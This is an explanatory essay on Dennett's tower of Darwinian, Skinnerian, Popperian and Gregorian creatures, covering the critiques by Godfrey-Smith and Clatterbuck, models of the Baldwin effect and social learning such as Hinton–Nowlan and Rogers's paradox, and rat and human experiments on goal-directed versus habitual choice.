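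The Popperian creature's advantage is that its *first* attempt is better than chance. This requires information about the world in a form that can affect its choice. Dennett warned against imagining this information as a replica of the world inside the head, with a little stove hot enough to burn a little finger. A flight simulator lets pilots make fatal mistakes safely, and a book describing the emergencies they might face would do so too, though less effectively.

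The information may be inherited or acquired. Infants who have just learned to crawl refuse to cross a sheet of glass over a visible drop, although they have never fallen. Rats that ate a new food before an injection made them sick later avoid anything that smells like it. Both are mistaken, because the glass would hold the infant and the food was harmless. An inner test saves lives but raises some false alarms, and it takes resources to acquire and maintain.

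Dennett took two terms from Gregory for the Gregorian floor. A well-designed tool, such as Gregory's example of scissors, stores *potential intelligence*, and someone who makes a clever move shows *kinetic intelligence*. A tool gives its user intelligence because its maker has already solved part of the problem. Copying a design takes much less work than creating it, so many people can use a good solution they could never have found themselves. Some populations of wild chimpanzees fish for termites with stripped sticks, but others don't, even though termites are available. Dennett took this to show that tool use both requires intelligence and confers it.

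On this account, words improve both the generator and the tester. Dennett asks his readers to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. They do it at once because the sentence specifies what to combine. He wonders whether a chimpanzee that knew men, ropes and bins could combine them this way. Words also improve testing, since a cook who has learned the word "allergen" can check a recipe for dangers that tasting it would not reveal.

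Dennett wrote less about the drawbacks of this floor. One drawback follows from his later comparison of words and other cultural items to viruses. A mind that readily takes in what others have made will also take in useless and harmful things.

*Darwin's Dangerous Idea* has one further step, science, in which people use generate and test deliberately and make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them. Science depends on records, because someone who fails after a long series of actions has to work out which action caused the failure, and this is very hard to do as events unfold. Writing and photography let people review what happened at their own pace and in any order. Dennett remarked that chimpanzees may be good natural psychologists but never compare notes. He called every other form of generate and test "willy-nilly", which is too sweeping, since a builder who sketches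 a roof and checks whether it will leak is testing deliberately without doing science.

### Competence without comprehension

A creature can belong to any of the first three floors without understanding why its behaviour works. Dennett calls this *competence without comprehension*, and it became a central theme of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). In *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck draws from the book the rule that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if we can explain its competence without it. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a similar rule in the 1890s, that we should explain an action by a lower mental faculty whenever we can.

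The theme continues the first step of the 1975 argument. Comprehension is a large part of what needs explaining, so it has to come late in the explanation and arise from parts that don't comprehend. The theme also corrects a misleading feature of the tower. Dennett likes to say that the Popperian creature asks itself what to think about next, but he adds that it only behaves *as if* it had asked.

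Dennett's rule is more open to dispute as a guide to interpreting particular animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought it simplest to assume that when chimpanzees behave as we do, they have similar psychological processes. Clatterbuck notes that evolutionary theory can support either view. Close kinship favours similar minds, but one momentous change in the human line might explain all the differences in language, tool use and social life more simply than many separate changes would. Dennett defends his rule as a null hypothesis, a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. That seems right, provided nobody treats the assumption as a finding, because an explanation without comprehension may be possible but false.

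### Are the kinds nested?

Godfrey-Smith observes that the four kinds could be nested or exclusive, and that Dennett mostly writes as if they were exclusive. The two books better support nesting, since in both Dennett calls Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset" of Darwinian ones.

The difficulty is that "Darwinian" can be read narrowly or broadly. If it means that a creature's behaviour is fixed at birth, Skinnerian creatures are not Darwinian, because they learn. They are a kind of Darwinian creature only if the word means something broader, such as having a design that natural selection produced. "Merely Darwinian", which Godfrey-Smith sometimes uses, is the clearest term for the narrow sense.

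Skinner's followers used rewards to train pigeons to do remarkably odd things, but Dennett points out that they never proved pigeons were not Popperian creatures. If the kinds are nested, successfully training an animal by reward gives no evidence about whether it can also test actions in advance.

Nesting is also an empirical claim about evolution, since it implies that no animal has a higher ability without the lower ones. At a conference in 2015, the psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor discussed Taylor's version of the tower, which had several extra floors, but both doubted that a tower was the right shape. Godfrey-Smith's diagram is a tower only at the bottom, and the more advanced abilities branch above it.

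### What counts as an inner test

The strict sense of "Popperian" fits Dennett's 1975 paper, where the inner environment supplied feedback on potential acts. The loose sense comes from his books of the 1990s and requires only that an animal use information to sort its options. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning is enough to satisfy the loose sense.

In classical conditioning an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before food arrived and began to salivate at the bell. A very simple mechanism could produce this. Suppose one nerve cell responds to food and makes a second cell fire, which starts the salivating. A third cell responds to the bell, but its connection to the second is too weak to have any effect. Whenever bell and food come together, the second and third cells are active at the same time, which strengthens the connection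 between them until the bell alone can start the salivating.

The dog now uses information about its surroundings to respond well in advance, but it has not compared options or assessed consequences. To show what is missing, Godfrey-Smith describes an animal capable only of classical conditioning. It could learn to expect food whenever a lever goes down, but this would not lead it to press the lever.

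The objection applies to one of Dennett's own examples, the rats that avoid a food after vomiting. *Kinds of Minds* presents them as Popperian creatures that put a possible act before a "bodily tribunal". That description fits only if the rat anticipates eating the food and the anticipated result causes its disgust. If the smell of the food causes the disgust directly, the rat has not tested an act, though its behavior looks the same from outside.

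Untried combinations of steps could distinguish a Popperian creature in the strict sense from one that has only learned aversions. Suppose each has learned what every step does at the food source with 64 sequences, but has never combined the steps. The strictly Popperian creature could work out that one untried sequence ends in poison and another in food. The other could avoid whatever smelled of poison, but it would have no basis for choosing between two new sequences that smelled alike. The strict sense is much harder to satisfy. Godfrey-Smith thinks people clearly satisfy it, and that some mammals and birds might.

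Classical conditioning also counts against step 6 of the 1975 argument. Godfrey-Smith classes it as instructive learning, because the pairing of events in the world directly determines what changes in the animal. Pavlov's dogs learned something, but the simple mechanism just described did not select the bell's connection from a set of variants. Godfrey-Smith agrees with Dennett that selection came first, since natural selection produced the mechanism. But he thinks the first kind of learning in the series he considers was probably not another form of selection.

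### How one kind could turn into the next

Clatterbuck accepts the general outline of the tower and asks how minds could have evolved from one level to the next. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated only about six million years ago, so the changes that produced human minds must have been easy enough to evolve in that time, but hard enough that other species did not evolve them as well.

She finds Dennett's account of the lower transition fairly clear. Nerve cells compete to form lasting connections, reward preserves the connections that led to it, and animals whose reward systems favour useful behaviour leave more offspring. She finds no comparable account of the change from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. She also asks what does the selecting inside a Popperian creature if there is no little person inside to judge its predictions. In Dennett's 2017 book, the internal model makes the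 predictions, and experience confirms or corrects them. But experience can correct a prediction about an act only after the animal has acted, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Separating two tests partly answers the puzzle. Experience tests whether the model is *accurate*, which requires contact with the world but not necessarily a trial of the particular act being considered. Something else must test whether a predicted outcome is *good*. A Skinnerian creature's reinforcers might do this, if predicted pain or food could trigger them as real pain or food does.

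Dennett replied the same year and conceded that he had skimped on the transitions. He described his four creatures as something like an engineer's specifications, which cover what a mind can do and give only a hint of how. The caricature makes the Skinnerian creature look like a lazy person who knows better but won't think before acting, and the Popperian one like a prudent person who builds models on purpose, but no real animal of either kind understands its situation that way.

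He then sketched the missing transition. He suggested that in simple Popperian creatures, the available options arouse immediate feelings, and these feelings rank the options. Some options have a bad "smell" before the animal tries them. The rat that learns to avoid a food after one bout of sickness is an extreme case of easy learning, on a range that extends to things an animal learns only with difficulty. Dennett saw the rat's aversion as a crude substitute for a model with more comprehension, because it is so easy to fool. He thought people have such reactions too. Some thinkers dismiss a hypothesis without examining it because it seems to imply purpose in nature, and part of becoming creative may be learning to tolerate the bad smell long enough to test the idea.

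This is a plausible intermediate step because it needs only small changes to mechanisms that Skinnerian creatures already have. It explains how an animal could rank its options without a judge in its head, but not how it comes to predict the result of a combination it has never met, which is the ability that separates the strict sense from the loose one. Godfrey-Smith's objection also applies again if feelings that rank options are enough to make a creature Popperian, even in a rudimentary way.

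Clatterbuck had a different worry about the Gregorian floor. Dennett compares words to DNA, to domesticated species and to viruses, and each comparison depends on different assumptions. A virus needs a host whose machinery it can use, so if words are like viruses, brains must already have been able to do something useful with them. For a word to help anyone, people must use it regularly in the same circumstances, and listeners must be able to notice what those circumstances have in common and be willing to cooperate. Saying "hammer" to a carpenter is useful only if the carpenter mends something with the hammer instead of throwing it. If all this required distinctively human understanding, words cannot have produced that understanding.

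Dennett answered that understanding grows out of using words and need not come first. Children use words before they know what words are, and they adjust what they mean by them to match other speakers, mostly without noticing. He credited the philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017) with helping to break the habit of assuming otherwise. Cooperation and shared attention could have evolved along with language, starting from the crude imitation that many species show. He suggested that only human ancestors took this route because their social life may have favoured more than signals such as alarm calls, which both report a danger and prompt a response to it. Their social life may also have favoured labels for things that can be used in several ways, but he did not say what about it would have done so.

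## Mathematical models of selection, learning and imitation, 1987–2010

At the food source with 64 possible sequences, a learner's discovery dies with it unless somebody passes it on. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a small simulation to argue that learning can help the next generation even if nobody passes on what they learn, because learning changes which genes do well.

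### Twenty genes and one good network

Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can be a 1, which includes the connection, a 0, which omits it, or a "?", which leaves the choice to learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible networks benefits the organism, and a network with 19 correct settings is no better than one with none. We can relabel the settings so that 1 is correct and 0 is wrong at every position.

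Learning in the model is as crude as possible. On each trial the organism sets all its "?" connections at random, and if it happens on the good network, it recognises this and stops. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets 1,000 trials in its life. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness of an organism that succeeds on trial *i* as

*F* = 1 + 19(1000 − *i*)/1000

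An organism born with the good network has a fitness of 20. One that finds it on trial 500 has 10.5, and one that never finds it has 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Each offspring gets a stretch of genes from one parent and the rest from the other, but inherits nothing that either parent learned. There is no mutation.

At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are "?". A newborn with even one 0 among its 20 genes cannot succeed. The probability of having no 0s is 0.75²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000.

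Not all of those three succeed. With ten "?" genes, an organism has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each trial and about a 62% chance over 1,000 trials. Belew (1990) used this figure in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* to estimate that about two organisms succeed in an average starting population, and he reports that his simulations agreed. The estimate looks too high because "?" is twice as common as 1 among genes that are not 0. Newborns without a 0 therefore have 13.3 "?" genes on average, and each extra one halves the chance per trial. Adding up the results for every possible number of "?" genes gives an average of about 0.6 successes.

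Even 0.6 is a great improvement on a population that cannot learn. If every gene were a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, a newborn would have the good network about once in a million births, or once in 1,000 generations. Hinton and Nowlan claimed that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, and a short calculation supports this. On a random trial by a random member of the starting population, each connection is correct with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.5²⁰, the same as for a newborn that cannot learn. The much better odds of the three organisms with no wrong genes make up for the trials wasted by the other 997. A trial also uses far fewer resources than a birth.

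Learning also gives partly correct genes a value. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms that have no 0 genes:

| Number of "?" genes | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fitness | 1.6 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 20.0 |

Without learning, only the last column would stand out. With learning, an organism with 12 "?" genes tends to leave more offspring than one with 14, so selection can improve the genes a little at a time. The food source that clicks after each correct step has a similar effect. According to *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on the Baldwin effect, average fitness in the original simulation reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

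### The Baldwin effect

James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution. In the *Baldwin effect*, a trait that each generation has to learn becomes inborn through natural selection. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) divides the process into two transitions. First, selection favours organisms that can learn the trait. Then, if the environment stays the same, selection favours those that have less to learn, until the trait is in the genes. The process is not Lamarckian, because nothing an organism learns alters the genes it passes on.

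The simulation showed the first transition clearly, as the wrong genes disappeared within a few dozen generations. But the second transition stalled with about 45% of the genes still "?". Hinton and Nowlan argued that an organism with only a few switches to set learns them almost at once, so it would gain very little from having them set at birth. This is consistent with Harvey's figures, in which going from eleven "?" genes to ten raises expected fitness by 58%, but going from one to none raises it by only 0.2%. Belew found that the share of "?" genes levelled off at about 30%, and expected the remaining ones to disappear very slowly.

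Harvey showed that many of the "?"s would never disappear. The first organism to succeed can have nearly 20 times the fitness of the others, and within ten generations more than half of the population's genes typically come from it. Wherever that organism had a "?", the "?" spreads too, which geneticists call hitch-hiking. After that, the differences in fitness are so slight that chance outweighs selection. If 300 of the 1,000 organisms have a 1 at some position, chance alone will typically change the number by about 15 in the next generation. These random changes, known as *genetic drift*, add up until every organism has the same form of the gene. If that form is "?", no 1 is left for selection to favour. After 500 generations, 19 of Harvey's 20 runs had at least one gene permanently stuck at "?".

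In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours learning, rather than the Baldwin effect itself. They followed many more runs until the outcome was settled, and counted how often the whole population ended with all 20 genes as 1. With learning, this happened in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. Without learning, they estimated the chance at about one in ten million by extrapolating from a fitted curve.

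The size of that gap depends heavily on the starting population. The non-learners in this comparison began with the correct form at only a quarter of their positions. When Santos and colleagues started non-learners with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, the good combination took over in under 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs, about as often as it did with learners. Learning helps greatly when correct genes are scarce at the start, but it makes little or no difference when they are common and can even be a hindrance.

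The 14 runs also contradict Hinton and Nowlan's explanation of why their own non-learners failed. They thought that mating would break up a good combination faster than it could spread. Santos and colleagues calculate that an organism with the good network mates about 20 times, and that each mating has about a 1 in 19 chance of passing on the whole combination. On average, slightly more than one offspring inherits it, which is enough for the combination to spread.

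Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to real animals. The first is that the organism can recognise the good network when it has it, so a reliable inner test, one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, must already have evolved. The second is that fitness is all or nothing. Hinton and Nowlan admitted that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think evolution usually has gentle slopes to climb even without learning. Santos and colleagues found no clear evidence of the effect in nature. The model still shows that learning can guide evolution even though genes do not record what was learned. It also suggests that not every useful habit will become an instinct, because the easier a habit is to learn, the less an animal gains by being born with it.

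Programs that simulate evolution can write what an organism learns into its genes, but this can give worse results than letting learning affect only which organisms reproduce. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compared the two methods on two problems. One was to find the largest set of points in a network with no two directly joined. The equivalent of learning was a repair step, which removed points from a candidate set until no two were joined. The Lamarckian version replaced the candidate with the repaired set, while the Baldwinian version judged the candidate by its repaired set but bred from the original. On one group of large networks, the Baldwinian version found sets of 42.1 points on average, compared with 37.8 for the Lamarckian version and 30.7 for evolution without repair. On the other problem, the Baldwinian and Lamarckian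 versions were almost equal. Earlier comparisons had found that Lamarckian search is often faster, but more likely to get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

Evolution can also speed up learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that neural networks needed 1,597 passes through their training data to reach a set standard, but only 148 after 4,000 generations of simulated evolution. The paper offers this as support for the Baldwin effect. The result shows that a lineage can become better prepared to learn, which differs from a learned trait becoming inborn.

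### Help from other organisms

Cooperation, like learning, can make an incomplete set of genes useful. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, removed the "?" genes and put the organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the correct gene. At the start only 30% of genes were correct, and about one group in 256 succeeded. The average number of correct genes per organism rose quickly from 6 to 16, then much more slowly, because 97% of groups already succeed when each member has 16 correct genes, and more would help little.

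Belew gave his simulated organisms a very simple form of culture. If a parent had found the good network, its offspring guessed each "?" connection correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. For an organism with ten "?" genes, this raised the chance of guessing them all correctly on a given trial from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 165. The population found the solution sooner than in his runs without culture. However, about 80% of its genes were still "?" when progress slowed, compared with 30% without culture, because the parents' help had removed most of the disadvantage of having to learn.

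When Belew changed the correct answer at several positions after 25 generations, only the population with culture adapted. It failed to adapt to a second change because one of the positions that mattered had become fixed by then.

Belew also let successful organisms advise unrelated members of the next generation. Advising two strangers helped less than advising their own offspring, because most strangers had at least one wrong gene and could not use the advice. Advising 16 strangers helped more.

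### One learner that behaves like a population

Skinner claimed that reward selects among an animal's acts much as natural selection selects among organisms. For one simple learning rule, the resemblance is mathematically exact, at least on average. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller studied a family of such rules in the 1950s, and the economist J. G. Cross later applied a version to economic behaviour.

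Suppose that an animal performs action *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, and that the action brings a reward *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1. After performing it, the animal raises the probability of that action and lowers the probability of every other action *j*:

*x*ᵢ ← *x*ᵢ + *θu*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)

*x*ⱼ ← *x*ⱼ − *θu*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

The small number *θ* sets how fast it learns. This is a precise version of the half of the law of effect about good results.

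The probability of action *i* can change in two ways. With probability *x*ᵢ the animal performs it, and *x*ᵢ rises by *θu*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ). With probability *x*ⱼ it performs some other action *j*, and *x*ᵢ falls by *θu*ⱼ*x*ᵢ. The expected change is therefore

*x*ᵢ · *θu*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) − Σ *x*ⱼ · *θu*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

where the sum covers every action except *i*. Multiplying out the first part gives *θx*ᵢ*u*ᵢ minus *θx*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, and the second of these is just the term missing from the sum. So the expected change simplifies to

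*θx*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)

where *ū* is the animal's average reward over all its actions, weighted by how often it performs them.

Apart from *θ*, this is the *replicator equation*, the standard equation for natural selection among competing types. In that equation, *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that is type *i*, and *u*ᵢ is how fast that type reproduces. A type becomes more common if it reproduces faster than average, just as an action becomes more common if it brings more than the average reward.

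Suppose a cat pulls a loop 20% of the time and claws at the door the other 80%. Pulling brings a reward of 0.9, and clawing, which works only occasionally, brings an average of 0.3. With *θ* = 0.1, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the expected change in the probability of pulling is 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.42) = 0.0096. After one trial, the probability of pulling is therefore just under 21% on average. For a single cat, it rises to 27.2% if the cat pulls the loop, or falls to about 19.4% if the cat claws, which is four times as likely.

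In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997), Börgers and Sarin considered players in a game, where the reward for an action depends on what the others do. They proved that as the learning steps become smaller and more frequent, the randomness disappears in the limit and learning of this kind follows the replicator equation. With larger steps, luck still matters. If clawing always brought a reward of exactly 0.3, about 1 cat in 1,100 would claw forever and never pull the loop, because every small reward for clawing makes pulling a little less likely. Others would try the loop and still settle on clawing. Similarly, genetic drift can eliminate the better of two types by chance in natural selection.

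The result makes Skinner's comparison exact, but only for selection. An action with a probability of zero stays at zero, so the equation doesn't explain how a cat comes to do anything new. Processes other than selection can also have similar equations. A learner that follows the gradient of its reward, much as in gradient descent, also adjusts each action according to how that action's reward compares with the average, but it weights the actions differently.

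### The same equation without any trials

Bayes' rule states how to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses when new evidence arrives. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability of hypothesis *i* beforehand, and let *u*ᵢ be its *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The new probability is

*x*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / *ū*

where *ū* is again the weighted average. The change is *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)/*ū*, which is the replicator equation for a population with separate generations. Likelihood takes the place of fitness.

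A gardener finds her seedlings eaten and thinks there is a 20% chance that slugs did it and an 80% chance that birds did. She notices a trail of slime, which she would expect with probability 0.9 if slugs ate the seedlings and 0.3 if birds did, since there are always a few slugs about. The probability that slugs did it rises to 0.18/0.42, or 43%. Similarly, if 20% of a beetle population have a gene that gives them nine surviving offspring each, while the others have three, 43% of the next generation will have the gene.

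In *Bayesian Methods and Universal Darwinism* (2010), John Campbell (not Donald Campbell) argues from this kind of similarity that Bayesian reasoning and natural selection are the same process in different materials. In his description, a reasoner copies the competing models, new data give them different likelihoods, and the better ones survive. He applies the idea to brains, science and, more tentatively, physics.

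The equation is not enough to show that a process works by selection. Nothing in the gardener's reasoning reproduces, and she did not have to test either hypothesis on more seedlings. She could do the calculation in one step. Selection and Bayesian updating both shift weight among a fixed list of candidates toward those that score above average, and any process that does this will fit the equation, whether or not anything was tried and rejected. Bayes' rule cannot add a hypothesis to the list, so if rabbits ate the seedlings and the gardener never thought of rabbits, she could not use the rule to discover the cause. To show that a brain or a computer program learns by selection, researchers have to find the variants and the trials in the mechanism itself, as immunologists did with antibodies.

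### When copying helps nobody in the end

Dennett's Gregorian creature gets its answers from others, without the effort of finding them. In a model published in *Does biology constrain culture* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers found that a population need not do better once some of its members can do this. The result has become known as Rogers's paradox, because one might expect the population to benefit.

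The model has two types of individual. Learners always work out the right behaviour for themselves, but doing so reduces their fitness. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation, which does not in itself reduce fitness. From time to time the environment changes, and all of the previous generation's behaviour becomes useless.

Let *b* be the benefit of behaving correctly, *c* the fraction of it that learning costs, *u* the chance of a change in each generation, and *p* the proportion of copiers. A learner's fitness is 1 + *b*(1 − *c*), and a copier's is 1 + *bq*, where *q* is the chance that its behaviour is correct. For that to happen, the environment must have stayed the same, and the individual it imitated must have been right. Learners are always right and other copiers are right with probability *q*, so

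*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

and therefore

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

which is the expression that *Does Culture Evolve?*, an online text with code for the model, uses to draw Rogers's curves. If we set *b* at 1, let learning cost 40% of the benefit, and have the environment change in one generation out of five, we get these values:

| Share of copiers | Copier's fitness | Learner's fitness | Average fitness |
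|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| 62.5% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they imitate is a learner with fresh information. As copiers spread, they increasingly imitate one another, and more of what they pick up is out of date. At 30% copiers, the population is better off than before, but copiers still do better than learners, so they keep spreading until their advantage is gone, at 62.5%.

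The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Copiers can invade whenever *u*, the rate at which copied information goes out of date, is less than *c*, the fitness lost by learning. Learners and copiers can then coexist stably only if they have the same fitness. A learner's fitness does not depend on how many copiers there are, so everyone ends up with the fitness that learners had when they were alone.

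This limits what the Gregorian layer can explain. Copiers can spread by relying on the efforts of others, so the spread of copying is not evidence that it has made a population better adapted. But the model leaves out most of what makes human culture useful. Its copiers imitate anyone and never check whether the behaviour works, and nobody improves on earlier behaviour.

### Copying with more discrimination

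Copying can raise average fitness if it reduces the fitness lost to learning. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda's *Critical Social Learning* (2007) describes one way this can happen. A critical learner copies first, and works out the answer for itself only if the copied behaviour fails. In a population of critical learners, everyone ends up behaving correctly. With the numbers above, copying is enough in four generations out of five. In the fifth, everyone has to learn individually, which reduces the benefit of correct behaviour from 1 to 0.6. Average fitness is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.92, well above 1.60. The calculation assumes that a critical learner can tell that a behaviour has failed without losing any fitness. This is reasonable for a fishing method, but not for eating a mushroom that may be poisonous.

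Individuals could also copy only when learning is hard. Suppose learning uses up 10% of the benefit for half of them and 70% for the other half, depending on the situation they happen to be in. The average loss is 40%, as before. If those who would lose 70% copy and the others learn, the learners have a fitness of 1.90 and the copiers 1.67, for an average of 1.78. Nobody gains by switching. Copiers still have plenty of fresh information to use, but it now comes only from individuals who lose little by learning.

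In 2010 Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues published *Why Copy Others?*, which reported the results of a tournament between many such strategies. They offered a prize of 10,000 euros and received 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In every round an agent could *innovate*, learning a new behaviour at random, *observe*, learning a behaviour another agent was performing, or *exploit*, performing a behaviour it knew and collecting the payoff. An observing agent might pick up the wrong behaviour or misjudge its payoff. Agents died at random, and those with better payoff records were more likely to leave offspring. The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together.

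The winner, *discountmachine*, came from Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. Its agents learned almost entirely by observing, and they gave less weight to older information. Successful entries generally spent few rounds learning and most of them exploiting, while entries that innovated a lot did badly. Copying helped even when it was full of errors, and even though observing took up a round just as innovating did.

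Copying succeeded in the tournament because the other agents had already done some of the testing. An agent that knows several behaviours usually performs the best of them, so an observer sees a selected sample. If payoffs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a behaviour picked at random would be worth 50 on average, but the best of three would average 75. Rogers's copiers lacked this advantage because the individuals they imitated had only one behaviour each and kept performing it whether or not it still worked. The tournament supports the Gregorian layer more strongly than Rogers's model does, since it shows how even an undiscriminating copier can benefit from other individuals' choices.

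However, a strategy can do well in a contest without raising everyone's average, and one that hardly ever innovates needs another source of new behaviours. In the tournament, some came from rival entries and some from copying errors. The rules also let every agent reproduce what it saw another agent do, an ability Thorndike's chicks did not seem to have.

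## What animal experiments show about the layers, 1981 to now

Rogers could stipulate that some of his creatures learned and others copied, but experimenters have to find out what real animals do. Popperian creatures are the hardest to identify, because an act that an animal has first tested in its head can look exactly like a habit. Experiments can also help to show whether real animals form a ladder, as they should if Dennett's four kinds are nested.

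### What a rat knows about a lever

A rat that presses a lever for food may be a model-free learner, which stores only that pressing has been rewarded, or a model-based learner, which stores that pressing produces a particular food. Both keep pressing as long as nothing changes. To tell them apart, experimenters use *outcome devaluation*. They make the food unattractive while the rat has no access to the lever, then return the lever and count the presses.

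In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then taught some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the second food. When the rats got the lever back, it delivered no food, and those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

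The experimenters had to withhold the food during the test. If the pellets had still arrived, a rat could have learned by pressing that the lever now brought something nasty, and the law of effect would explain the change. The control group also mattered, because feeling ill might make any rat less active. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and further tests showed that the aversions were about equally strong. Later experimenters have taken similar care. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats ate one food for 15 minutes before an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick, and ate the other food on a different day with a harmless injection. The levers in the conditioning chamber stayed retracted, so the sickness never followed a press.

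The rats in the 1981 experiment had learned that pressing brought a certain food and, separately, that this food was bad. They then pressed less, even though pressing had never led to anything unpleasant. Skinner's theory does not obviously explain this, because in that theory an act gains or loses strength only through its own consequences. However, the rats had only one familiar act and one familiar result to consider, and did not have to compare several plans. The thought of the pellets might have put them off pressing without any planning.

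Later experiments by the same research group suggest how the inner test works. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half the rats got lithium chloride, which causes sickness, right after a session with sugar. The others got it six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had been injected right away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much.

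A rat that foresaw the whole sequence, ending in sickness, should have given up both actions. In a second experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats that tasted it again did reduce the first action. Apparently the sickness had changed how sugar would taste, but a rat had to taste it again to learn this, and only then did the new value affect the action two steps before the sugar. The 1981 rats had already had the chance to learn this, because they ate the pellets several times while acquiring their aversion.

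This bears on Clatterbuck's question about what does the judging inside a Popperian creature. In a rat, the judging seems to depend partly on a stored record of how good the food was the last time the animal had it. But Robert Rescorla found that rats reduced an action after a single bout of sickness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so the action he measured came closer to the reward. They think classical conditioning directly influences actions next to the reward. If so, only the earlier actions are good evidence of the inner test that a Popperian creature needs.

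Practice can also change the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with long training kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted. Such an animal reverses the order of the tower within its own life, because it first acts on what it expects and later acts from habit. But practice does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had just had access to alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 training sessions. Some individuals became more habitual over time and others became less so. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training behaved much as Adams and Dickinson's rats did, pressing less for a flavoured drink when they had just had 45 minutes of access to it. The same animal can evidently be more Skinnerian or more Popperian at different times, which fits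 a nested reading of the tower better than an exclusive one.

### The two-step task

In a devaluation test, the experimenter has to spoil a reward. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a test for people that uses ordinary wins and losses instead.

The player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink pair of pictures 70% of the time and to a blue pair otherwise. Option B does the reverse. The player then picks one picture from the pair and may win money. Each picture has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning. In the version that *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes, each person plays 201 rounds.

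The informative rounds are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A, because choosing A has just led to a win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because it now rates blue more highly and B leads there more often. If the player now thinks the best blue picture wins 70% of the time and the best pink one 40%, then A's chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 and B's is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61. The table shows which way each kind of learner shifts.

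| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | Towards the same first choice | Towards the same first choice |
| Unusual pair, win | Towards the same first choice | Towards the other one |
| Usual pair, no win | Towards the other one | Towards the other one |
| Unusual pair, no win | Towards the other one | Towards the same first choice |

People's choices showed both influences. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would, but the kind of transition also mattered. Daw and colleagues also looked at activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Many scientists had taken this signal as a sign of model-free learning, but it reflected both kinds of learning, in the same proportions as the choices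 did. Two layers that are separate in Dennett's diagram may therefore share much of their machinery.

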